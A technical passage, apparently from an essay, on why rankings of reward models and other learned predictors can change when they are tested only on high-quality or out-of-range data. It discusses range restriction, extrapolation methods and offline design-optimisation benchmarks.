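Machine translation offers a test of this kind, because researchers have long used learned models to score translations. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with expert ratings of alternative translations of the same sentence. They then repeated the comparison on sentences whose translations all lacked major errors, using samples of the same size. On English–German data, all fourteen scoring methods correlated less with the expert ratings, and their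 ranking partly changed.

| Scoring method | All translations | High-quality only | k implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.63 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.470 | 0.292 | 0.57 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 | 0.76 |
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 | 0.40 |

If range restriction alone explained the results, the last column would be about the same in every row. COMET and GEMBA-MQM had about equal correlations on all outputs but very different ones on the best outputs, which suggests that their errors change differently with quality. The formula is only a rough guide because these are averages of rank correlations and many of the ratings are tied.

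The ties may also explain part of the change in order. Agrawal and colleagues note that most scoring methods rarely give equal scores to equally good translations, with exceptions such as GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which look for specific errors. Those two methods have the highest implied k of the fourteen. But recognising that two answers are equally good doesn't improve best-of-N selection, so a lead that comes from handling ties well wouldn't make GEMBA-MQM better at it.

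### False reversals from small samples

A test set of 3,000 random pairs contains about 30 with both outputs in the top 10%. With 30 pairs, the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 9 points. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points. Even the 20-point gap in the invented example would then be 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a reversal.

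Noise can easily make the ranking look reversed when it isn't. Suppose A's true accuracy on top pairs is 65% and B's is 61%. In a sample of 30 such pairs, B will come out ahead about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 90 top pairs, which means drawing about 9,000 random pairs. A 4-point gap requires more than 2,000 top pairs, or over 200,000 random ones. Fewer pairs are needed if the models tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, and more are needed if many pairs share a prompt or a response.

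Translation researchers have already had a similar scare, when automatic scores seemed to fail on strong systems. The 2019 Conference on Machine Translation reported that these scores agreed well with human ratings across all the competing translation systems. But when only the best four systems remained, the correlation fell towards zero or below for seven of 18 language pairs.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked this by moving a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best. With four systems per window, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings varied widely at every level of quality, with no consistent trend. For German–English, the widely used BLEU score agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and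 colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell whether the scores become less reliable as quality rises.

### Cutting on true reward

The results also depend on how "best" is defined. Selecting outputs with high true reward excludes the poor responses that a reward model scores too highly.

A version of this problem occurs in forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) simulates an outcome that is partly predictable and partly random. One forecast equals the predictable part, and another always adds 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the first forecast has a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the second has the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. The random part usually raises the highest outcomes, so even the best possible forecast is usually too low for them, and adding a constant reduces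 the error.

Adding a constant can't raise a reward model's pairwise accuracy, but it does affect tests that measure how far scores are from human ratings.

In weather forecasting, counting false alarms can change which models do better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based one on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally had the smallest errors on the records that occurred. When the measure also counted records that a model forecast but that did not occur, the AI models generally did better, especially several days ahead.

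The physics-based model forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. It missed 47% of the real records, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73% of the real records, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. The measure that counts false alarms can penalise them three times as heavily as misses, so it isn't neutral either.

Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the difference to calibration and find that the four models contain roughly the same information about extremes. A test that used only the order of the forecasts would therefore probably have shown much less difference between the models.

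A poor response with a top score is the best-of-N counterpart of a false alarm. GEMBA-MQM, the best method on high-quality translations in the table above, often gave perfect scores to GPT-4 translations in which human experts had found errors.

### Cutting on a shared score

Sometimes a developer has human labels only for responses that the current reward model, A, selected. Comparing A with a new model, B, on those responses is biased against A, because the selection removed most of the variation in A's scores but less of the variation in B's.

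Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, work through a similar case. Two tests have correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with job performance, and 0.50 with each other. If an employer keeps only the top 10% on the better test, the correlations fall to 0.23 and 0.31, so the better test now looks worse. The order is already reversed when the employer keeps the top 60%. This happens even though the tests are unchanged and the noise is the same size at every score level.

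Among people the first test has already picked, the second test better predicts who will do best, so it would be useful as a second filter. But this reversal is misleading as a guide to which test should select from all applicants.

Keeping only the outputs with the highest average of the two models' scores creates a different distortion. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.50. When they kept only the top half of candidates by the sum of the two scores, the correlation fell to 0.05. For two unrelated predictors, it fell from zero to −0.47. A candidate with a low score on one predictor can pass only with a high score on the other, so the two scores seem to conflict among the candidates who remain. Sackett and Yang (2000) review the many forms of range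 restriction.

Reward models add a complication because the spread of their raw scores is arbitrary. If A's scores vary ten times as much as B's, selecting outputs by their average score is almost the same as selecting them by A's score alone. Putting both sets of scores on the same scale before averaging avoids this.

Pearson's formula can also be reversed to estimate the full-range correlation. The psych R package's *rangeCorrection* function does this by replacing k with 1/k, which turns the 0.23 in Dunbar and Linn's example back into 0.50. A related formula recovers the 0.45 for the other test. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) gives a hiring example in which a leadership test appears to be a better predictor than the ability test used for selection, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.29. After correction, the ability test has the higher correlation, 0.46 compared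 with 0.40.

These corrections assume a linear relationship and constant noise. Carretta and Ree report that the corrections become less accurate when selection is extreme. Because they assume that a reward model doesn't fail on the highest-reward outputs, they can't show whether it does. But if the corrected correlations restore the original order, range restriction alone is enough to explain the apparent reversal.

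### Cutting on each model's own score

For best-of-N, the natural measure is the mean true reward of the responses each model scores highest, which is the average height of its calibration curve over those scores. *Poolwise* (2026) uses this kind of measure, keeping the top-scored 30% of responses in its main analysis. It pools responses from many prompts, so adding a constant to all scores for one prompt can change which responses are kept without changing any comparison within that prompt. A test meant to predict best-of-N should select the top responses separately for each prompt.

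The scores themselves can't be used to measure quality after such a cut. For the same two normal models, with correlations of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, the top 10% of scores average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The mean true reward of those responses is only 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.40 for A and 0.7 × 1.75 = 1.23 for B. Very high scores are partly due to errors in a response's favour, so selecting high scores also selects those errors. The overstatement is larger for B, the noisier model, but A still has the higher mean true reward.

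The bias disappears if each score equals the average true reward of all responses with that score. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by their own value because an ideal forecast then remains unbiased in every group. Raw reward-model scores would need recalibrating against human labels before they could be interpreted as average true rewards.

Noisy human ratings have the same problem. If a single rating determines which responses enter the top 10%, some get in because the rater was generous, and the selected responses' average rating overstates their quality. A second, independent rating of the selected responses avoids the bias.

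Selecting responses by a model's own score also makes it much easier to get a large enough sample. To find the top 10% by true reward, a researcher has to label everything, and labeling 3,000 separate random pairs takes 6,000 labels but yields only about 30 pairs with both responses in the top 10%. A reward model can score any number of responses without labels, so the researcher only has to label those at the top. If the researcher labels 1,000 responses from a model's top 10%, each to a different prompt and each either right or wrong, the standard error of the model's share of correct answers is at most 1.6 percentage points.

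## Regression models tested beyond their training range

During optimisation, a reward model scores a different mix of responses from the one used to rank it. The same happens to any regression model (a model that predicts a number from some inputs) when people apply it to unusual cases. Researchers have compared many regression models both on ordinary data and beyond it, and their results give some idea of how often the models' ranking changes and why.

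### Reweighting ordinary data

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, introduced the standard correction for covariate shift. It gives each training example an *importance weight*:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_test and p_train are the densities of the test and training inputs. A training example counts four times as much in the fit if inputs like it are four times as common at test time as in training.

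Suppose the quality of an answer is a curved function of its length alone, and someone fits a straight line to it. Ordinary least squares gives the "training line" in the table, and importance-weighted least squares gives the "weighted line".

| Length (words) | True quality | Share in training | Share at test | Training line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 2.28 | 3.24 |
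| 200 | 5 | 40% | 15% | 4.60 | 4.92 |
| 300 | 7 | 15% | 40% | 6.92 | 6.60 |
| 400 | 8 | 5% | 40% | 9.24 | 8.28 |

The training line has a mean squared error of 0.17 on the training mix and 0.64 on the test mix, and the weighted line has the reverse. Which line has the lower error therefore depends on where the test points lie. A quadratic curve passes through all four points, so it has no error on either mix and weighting wouldn't change it. With enough data, weighting improves a fit only when the chosen family of models can't match the true relation.

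The same weights can correct a comparison between models. The weighted average of the errors on the training mix estimates the error on the test mix, so a test set drawn from the training mix can show that the weighted line will have the lower error on the test mix. This estimate is less precise than one made from the test mix itself. In the example, 400-word answers are 5% of the sample and carry 40% of the weight, so 100 labelled answers give about the same precision as 23 drawn from the test mix.

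For best-of-N, the importance weight at score quantile u is N·u^(N−1), the density in the best-of-N identity. Weighting works in principle because this weight never exceeds N, but 1,000 labelled responses from the starting policy give only about as precise an estimate as 31 labelled best-of-64 outputs.

Weighting fails where there are no training data. If the test set includes 800-word answers but the training set has none, computing their weight means dividing by zero, and reweighting shorter answers can't show how good an 800-word answer is. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, point out that these methods need training data wherever test data can fall, which rules out extrapolation. A similar problem arises with responses that reinforcement learning reaches but the starting policy almost never writes.

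### What each kind of model predicts past the data

Beyond the range of its training data, a model's prediction depends largely on its mathematical form. Four models fitted to the example could make the following predictions for an 800-word answer.

| Model | Predicted quality at 800 words |
|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 2 |
| Tree ensemble | 8 |
| ReLU network that joins the four points with straight pieces | 12 |
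| Training line | 18.5 |

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts the average training outcome in each. A random forest averages many such trees, so it can't predict anything above the largest outcome in its training data, and its prediction stays flat past the last data point.

A ReLU network is built from units that compute max(0, z). The function it computes has a finite number of linear pieces, so along any straight path away from the data, its output eventually follows a straight line, whose slope the training data may barely constrain. In *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023), a neural network fitted to a cubic curve matched it almost perfectly inside the training range but behaved arbitrarily outside it.

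A fitted formula continues its own rule, whether or not the rule still holds.

Past 400 words, quality might level off at 8 (as the tree ensemble predicts), keep rising by 1 point per hundred words (the ReLU network) or turn down (the quadratic). All three possibilities fit the training data perfectly, so testing on answers of up to 400 words can't show which model will be best at 800.

### Simple and flexible models on held-out clusters

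*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) tested how much accuracy flexible models lose outside their training range. It used nine datasets, with targets such as the melting temperature of compounds, the strength of concrete and the weight of fish. It compared a random forest and a small neural network, which used all the original inputs, with a linear model that used a single engineered feature. To find that feature, a program built 500,000 candidates by raising inputs to various powers, or taking their logarithms, and multiplying several of the results together. It kept the candidate that correlated best with the target on a separate validation set.

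Each dataset was divided ten times at random and ten times by cluster. For the cluster splits, an algorithm grouped similar inputs, and each group went entirely to training, validation or testing. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the standard deviation of the test outcomes.

| | Random splits | Held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one-feature line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, flexible models | 0.33 | 0.77 |
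| Comparisons the line won | 13% | about 40% |

The flexible models' lead over the linear model narrowed a great deal on held-out clusters, mainly because the flexible models got worse, but they still won most comparisons. The order changed in some datasets, however. For fish weight and heat capacity, the linear model roughly matched the flexible models on random splits and almost always beat them on held-out clusters.

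The design may have favoured the linear model. In the cluster splits, the search for its feature used target values from a validation cluster outside the training data, but the flexible models did not use those values. Muckley and colleagues also left the flexible models at their default settings. A held-out cluster can lie between the training clusters, so the cluster splits test unfamiliar inputs more than extreme ones.

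### TabularMath and the choice of metric

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, directly tested how well models predict extreme outcomes. They turned 114 mathematics problems into programs and used each program to fill a table with inputs and the resulting answers. In the "top" split, a model trains on the 80% of rows with the lowest answers and predicts the answers for the remaining 20%.

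A program computes every answer, so the answers contain no noise. Selecting the highest ones doesn't select for lucky errors the way it did in the forecasting example. The inputs also shift only mildly. In the main experiment, 96% of the test answers were above every training answer, but 82% of the test rows had all their main inputs within the training range.

The main experiment used 100 tables built from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each table had 102 training rows and 26 test rows. An answer counts as exact if it rounds to the correct whole number. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions that do only as well as always guessing the average test answer, and negative for worse ones.

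| Method | Exact answers, random split | Exact answers, top split | Median R², top split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Ordinary least squares | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |

PySR searches for a formula that fits the numbers. GPT-OSS-120B is a language model that reads the rows as text. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, and XGBoost is a tree ensemble. The top-split results for GPT-OSS-120B cover the 87 tables with a score.

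TabPFN gives more than twice as many exact answers as least squares on the random split but about half as many on the top split. However, TabPFN is still far ahead of least squares on the top split by median R². GPT-OSS-120B also gives more exact answers than TabPFN on the top split but has a lower median R², because it tends to get a table either entirely right or badly wrong.

Neither metric measures ranking, which best-of-N depends on. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a predictor that is exactly 1 too high on every row. It gets no exact answers, but its R² is 0.99 if the true answers have a standard deviation of 10. It would also rank every pair of rows correctly, so selecting the highest prediction would always pick the best row.

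Even the reversal in exact answers is partly a product of averaging. In 14 of the 100 tables, the answer is a linear function of the inputs. On the top split, least squares gets every answer right in those tables, while TabPFN gets 33.5% right. In the other 86, the published breakdown implies about 0.8% for least squares and 3.6% for TabPFN. TabPFN also leads on those 86 tables on the random split, where its overall score is too high to come from the linear tables alone. On the linear tables, it can at best tie with least squares. The order therefore reverses in the overall average but not within either group. The average reverses because TabPFN loses most of its large lead on the nonlinear tables.

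More training data widened TabPFN's lead on ordinary rows but helped little on the top split. Increasing the training data from 128 to 2,048 rows per table raised its rate of exact answers by 22.5 points on the random split and 0.4 points on the top split. With 2,048 rows, another neural network, TabM, overtook TabPFN in median R² on the top split (0.46 vs. 0.28), though TabPFN still gave more exact answers on both splits.

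PySR gave the most exact answers on both splits of the GSM8K tables, because a model that has found the true rule remains accurate beyond the training range.

### Tails of molecular properties

Chemists often want molecules with more extreme properties than any known molecule has. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested models by holding out molecules with unusually low or high property values. Across ten properties, even the best model's average error was three times as large on these molecules as on ordinary ones.

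Pretraining three chemical language models on large collections of molecules without property labels lowered their error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35%. It made almost no difference to their average error on molecules in the tails, where property values are rare and extreme. For two of the models, MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, it also reduced R² within the tails, by 53% and 39%. A developer choosing between the pretrained and unpretrained versions of either model on ordinary data would therefore have picked the one whose predictions followed extreme values less well.

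The weak models usually grouped the rare molecules together as unusual but failed to predict values outside the range of the training data. A reward model with this fault could still be useful for best-of-N, because its highest-scoring responses would include good ones.

*S1-Omni* (2026) distinguishes this kind of compression from a worse failure. For one molecular property, the model's predictions rose with the true values but not steeply enough, an error that recalibration could fix. For properties that depend on electronic structure, the model often got the order wrong in the tails. A model can have low average error even when its predictions correlate negatively with the true values in the tails, because most of the data lie in the middle.

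*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compared methods that estimate a language model's full benchmark score from its answers to a tenth of the questions. When fitted on weaker models and tested on the strongest 30%, all but one of the methods that learn from other models' results did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions. The methods that did worse rely on patterns among the weaker models that no longer hold among the strongest.

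Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, choose between regression models by testing them on held-out points from the boundary of the training data instead of a random sample. In four engineering applications, the models chosen this way extrapolated better but interpolated worse than those chosen by the usual method. They were also simpler in most cases.

### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

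Data alone can't determine a curve where there are no data, so every extrapolation method adds an assumption. The methods below differ in what they assume and how far past the data that assumption lets them extrapolate.

The simplest assumption limits how quickly the curve can change. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes a method by Pfister and Bühlmann that assumes the curve's derivatives outside the data stay within the bounds seen inside. The method gives a range instead of a single prediction. In the length example, quality rises by 1 to 3 points per hundred words between one length and the next. If that continues, an 800-word answer has a quality between 12 and 20. The assumption therefore rules out quality levelling off or falling, which are the cases that matter most for overoptimisation.

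Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that the noise η shifts the input before the curve g acts on it, so Y = g(X + η). The usual regression model adds the noise to the outcome instead, so Y = g(X) + η. Under engression's assumption, an observation at the edge of the data contains information about the curve past the edge. For example, if the edge is at X = 4 and the noise is +1, the outcome is g(5).

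Engression uses noise in the inputs to extrapolate, by fitting the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, not only the average. If the true function g always rises or always falls, the method can recover the median curve up to the largest training input plus the largest noise, so more noise lets it extrapolate further. Under the usual model, which adds noise to the output instead, the noise gives no information about the curve beyond the training range.

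Shen and Meinshausen compared methods on 590 prediction problems from real datasets, with all test inputs outside the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error was more than 10% above the best method's on the same problem. They chose the settings for engression and the neural network by cross-validation within the training range.

| Method | More than 10% worse than the best |
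|---|---|
| Engression | 28% |
| Linear regression | 54% |
| Neural network trained on squared error | 56% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% |

Linear models often came second, perhaps because many real relations are close to linear beyond the range of the training data. Cross-validation was an imperfect way to choose the neural network's settings. Compared with the average over all settings, the chosen settings reduced the share in the table from 83% to 56%, but increased the share of cases with more than double the best method's error from 21% to 25%.

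Extreme value theory starts from a different regularity. Above a high threshold u, the tails of most common distributions have nearly the same shape, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X ≤ x given X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ measures how spread out the tail is, and γ measures how heavy it is. A positive γ means the tail is heavy, a γ of zero means it is light, and a negative γ means it has an upper limit. Statisticians estimate both parameters from the observations above u, then use the formula to estimate values rarer than any in the sample.

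Suppose 5% of a reward model's scores exceed 2, and σ is 0.5. The score that only one response in a thousand exceeds is then about 3.2 if γ = −0.3, 4.0 if γ = 0 and 5.7 if γ = 0.3. Estimating how good the responses with those scores are also requires an assumption about how scores and true reward are related in the tail.

Progression, the method of Buriticá and Engelke, makes such an assumption about inputs and outcomes. It converts both to a common scale, on which each follows a Laplace distribution. Theory shows that on this scale, for many models, the median outcome becomes almost a straight-line function of the input when the input is large. The method fits this line near the edge of the data, extends it and converts it back to the original scale, where it can be strongly curved. The method's guarantee doesn't cover every relation between input and outcome, and in their simulations Buriticá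 and Engelke avoid noise with heavier tails than the signal.

The method was tested on artificial data with inputs far outside the training range. In one experiment with two inputs, ordinary random forests did worst under every shift, forests that extrapolate linearly did better, and engression and progression did better still. In a second experiment, engression did best under some shifts. Forests that extrapolate linearly also did fairly well when the shifted input had a strong linear effect, because their assumption was then correct.

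Engelke and colleagues describe a way to fit a classifier to the most extreme training examples and apply it to still more extreme inputs. This works if large inputs follow a stable pattern as they grow, because the best classifier for very large inputs then depends only on an input's direction, not its size. The accuracy of the fit depends on the number of extreme examples, which may be a small fraction of the sample.

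### Evidence that the order usually survives

In the largest comparisons of models under distribution shift, the models mostly kept their order. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but the models lay close to a straight line when their two accuracies were plotted against each other on axes that stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

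| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
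| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The pattern held for models as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers and large neural networks. Because the fit is so close, a model that is clearly better on ordinary data will almost always be better on the shifted data too. Models near the top of a leaderboard may have such similar scores that small departures from the line change their order.

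Overlapping mistakes can explain why models keep their ranking when the test data changes. If model A is right on every example that B gets right, and on some others too, no change in the mix of examples can put B ahead. In the length example, the training line is closer to the truth at 100 and 300 words and the weighted line is closer at 200 and 400, so changing the mix can reverse their order. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites Mania and Sra's proposal that most benchmarks have both this overlap and only mild shifts.

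Selecting for very high scores shifts the test distribution much more than taking new photographs does. The test images in these studies also didn't depend on the models' outputs, whereas in best-of-N the reward model's scores, including their errors, determine which outputs it is tested on.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, where models have to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

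Teney and colleagues examined the same dataset and found that models that did better at familiar hospitals sometimes did worse at the new one. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The pattern was obvious once they added models trained to rely on different features of the images. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

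Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because of how researchers chose models. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the negative relation disappeared from the plot. Choosing models by accuracy on familiar data also hides this relation, because it discards the models that would do best on unfamiliar data.

Their explanation is that models can use some features that predict the outcome everywhere and others, such as an image's background, that predict it only in familiar data. Relying more on the background can raise accuracy on familiar data while lowering it elsewhere. A reward model could rely on answer length in the same way.

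*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies label noise as another factor. It used images of handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label. When some training labels were wrong and the models fitted even those, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted data. When the labels were clean, or training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones, models with higher ordinary accuracy did better on the shifted data, as is usual. Human preference data contain many inconsistent labels, so this result could matter for reward models, although the experiment was on image classification.

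Developers may be able to tell in advance which pattern to expect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on ordinary and on shifted data. Agreement on the two kinds of data was closely related only when accuracy on them was, and the two relations then followed almost the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a developer could compare how often reward models agree on ordinary pairs and on pairs of high-scored responses. But agreement can't show which model is right, and models that share a bias towards length would agree about long answers even when they are all wrong.

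## Searching for the best design with a learned predictor

Engineers and biologists often want a design that beats everything they have tested, such as a DNA sequence that binds a protein more tightly or a robot body that runs faster. If new tests are expensive, they can fit a predictor to the designs they already have, search for new designs that it scores highly, and test only those. This is called *offline model-based optimisation*. The search tends to find designs unlike those the predictor was trained on, much as optimising against a reward model tends to produce outputs unlike its training data.

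*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) explains how such a search can find a design better than any in the data. Suppose a design's quality is the sum of contributions from separate parts, and the best version of each part appears somewhere in the data. The predictor can then learn the contributions, and the search can combine the best parts. But the search also finds designs that the predictor wrongly scores highly. Staying close to the training data avoids many of these mistakes, but the best designs are usually some distance from it.

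The simplest search is gradient ascent. A design is a list of numbers x, and the predictor f̂ is a neural network. Each step changes x slightly in the direction that raises the predicted value fastest:

x ← x + α∇f̂(x)

Here α is the step size. Trabucco and colleagues start from the 128 best training designs and take 200 steps from each. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more elaborate methods, which either try to make the predictor more accurate on unfamiliar designs or train a generative model to produce good designs.

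### A benchmark that withholds the best designs

Design-Bench removes the best designs from the training data, so a successful search has to find designs better than any the predictor was trained on. The table shows four of its tasks. A fifth, TF-Bind-10, is like TF-Bind-8 but uses sequences of ten letters.

| Task | Design | Top share withheld | Source of true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Bind-8 | DNA sequence of eight letters | 50% | Measurements of every possible sequence |
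| Ant | 60 numbers describing a robot's legs | 40% | Simulation |
| D'Kitty | 56 numbers describing another robot's legs | 40% | Simulation |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers describing a chemical formula | 20% | Random forest |

For Superconductor, the "true" value is itself predicted by a random forest trained on all the data, including the withheld part. The random forest plays the same role as a gold reward model, and a search could exploit its mistakes too.

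Scores are scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, and a search can find designs that score above 1. On TF-Bind-8, plain gradient ascent raised the best score from 0.439 in the training data to 0.977. On Ant, it started from designs that scored up to 0.565, but the best design it produced scored 0.293.

These figures give the highest true value among the 128 designs that each method proposes. Selecting the best design by its true value, rather than its predicted value, hides many bad proposals. In a later comparison of 22 methods on Ant, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES had the highest maximum score (1.712) but the lowest median (−0.041). Best-of-N with a reward model selects its output by predicted reward, without a final check against true values.

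### How this differs from optimising against a reward model

Gradient ascent edits the design itself, so it can reach designs that nobody would have sampled, while best-of-N and reinforcement learning score only responses that a policy has written. Design searches also usually have no KL penalty, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far they go. A predictor that fails under gradient ascent might therefore do well under best-of-64.

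The training data also differ. Design predictors learn from measured values, so the distance between a prediction and the true value is meaningful. Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs, which leave the scale of their scores arbitrary.

### Error on the withheld designs

In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested whether predictors with lower error on the withheld high-quality designs lead the search to better designs. They trained five kinds of predictor, each with eight random seeds. One was the plain gradient-ascent baseline, and the other four (COMs, IOM, ICT and Tri-Mentoring) try to make predictions more reliable away from the training data. For each of the 40 runs, they measured the squared error on the withheld designs, then ran gradient ascent and recorded the best true value it found.

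Lower squared error was only weakly correlated with better final designs on D'Kitty, with a rank correlation of 0.23. On TF-Bind-8 the correlation was −0.24, so runs with lower error tended to find slightly worse designs.

Tan and colleagues argue that a search only needs the predictor to rank designs correctly. If the predictor is any strictly increasing function of true quality, its highest-scored design is the best design, however large its errors. They therefore propose a measure of ranking, the *area under the precision–coverage curve* (AUPCC). For each k, precision is the share of the k designs with the highest predicted values that belong to the true top k, and coverage is k divided by the total number of designs.

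For example, the true order of the five responses from the first section is V, W, X, Y, Z. Reward model A orders them X, V, W, Y, Z, and reward model B orders them V, W, Z, Y, X.

| k | True top k | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | V, W | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | V, W, X | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | V, W, X, Y | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | All | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.60 for A and 0.68 for B. B therefore has the higher AUPCC, although A has the higher pairwise accuracy. With five items, a perfect order scores 0.80 because the curve starts at a coverage of 0.2. For long lists, a perfect order scores close to 1 and a random order about 0.5.

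On all five tasks, the correlation with the final result was higher for AUPCC than for squared error, though on TF-Bind-10 both were negative.

| Task | Correlation of final result with squared error | Correlation of final result with AUPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

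A positive number means that runs which did better on the measure found better designs. For D'Kitty, Tan and colleagues also report a higher AUPCC correlation, 0.64, in their text and scatter plot. Even so, AUPCC predicted design quality moderately well on two tasks and poorly on the other three.

The 40 runs also come from only five kinds of predictor, and runs of the same kind tend to be similar. With five independent points, a rank correlation must reach 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test.

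The comparison may be unfair to squared error, because the errors seem to be in two different units. On Ant, the squared errors are about 160,000 for ICT and Tri-Mentoring but about 9 for the other three methods. On TF-Bind-8, they are below 0.2 for ICT and Tri-Mentoring and above 5 for the others. Raw scores run into the hundreds on Ant but only up to about 1 on TF-Bind-8, so this pattern would appear if the errors for ICT and Tri-Mentoring were in raw units and the others in standard deviations. Much of the ranking by squared error would then result from the difference in units, and the low correlations would be weak evidence against squared error measured in consistent units.

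A predictor with a lower mean squared error can be worse at picking the best design, even when the test uses only high-quality designs. This doesn't depend on those correlations. For example, 10,000 high-quality designs might have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A predictor that is always 1 too high, like the one in the TabularMath example, has a mean squared error of 1 but still picks the best design. Another predictor is exact except that it gives the worst design a value of 2. Its mean squared error is only 0.0004, but it picks the worst design.

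The second predictor's mistake also barely lowers AUPCC. The worst design takes one place in every predicted top k, which matters a lot for k = 1 and hardly at all for k = 1,000. AUPCC averages over all k, so it is still about 0.999. Like pairwise accuracy, it spreads its weight over the whole test set, so a defect at the very top can leave it almost unchanged. The withheld sets are also broad, with up to half of all designs, and much less extreme than the top 1% of a reward model's scores.

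The average results on Ant show how far AUPCC and the outcome of a search can diverge.

| Predictor | AUPCC on withheld designs | Best true value found |
|---|---|---|
| COMs | 0.744 | 0.916 |
| IOM | 0.649 | 0.889 |
| ICT | 0.443 | 0.915 |
| Gradient-ascent baseline | 0.363 | 0.273 |
| Tri-Mentoring | 0.346 | 0.891 |

Tri-Mentoring ranks the withheld designs worse than chance, yet its search finds designs far better than any in the training data. The baseline has almost the same AUPCC, but its search fails. One likely reason that ranking and search results differ is that the search never reaches the withheld designs. It generates new designs, and its path depends on the predictor's slope around them.

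### How much a ranking loss helps

Tan and colleagues also trained predictors to rank designs correctly. Their method, RaM, samples lists of 1,000 training designs and applies a ranking loss to each list. Its best version uses ListNet, a loss that turns the true and predicted values into two sets of probabilities and penalises the difference between them. Two versions of RaM had the best average ranks of the 22 methods across the five tasks, at 2.2 and 2.7. The next best method had an average rank of 5.9.

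Most of the gain over plain gradient ascent on Ant came from something other than the loss, however.

| Training and search procedure | Squared-error loss | ListNet loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.280 |
| RaM | 0.933 | 0.949 |

Within RaM, switching from squared error to ListNet changed the average result by 2% or less on every task, and squared error did slightly better on TF-Bind-10. When one complete method outperforms another, the improvement may therefore come from other differences in training and search rather than from the loss.

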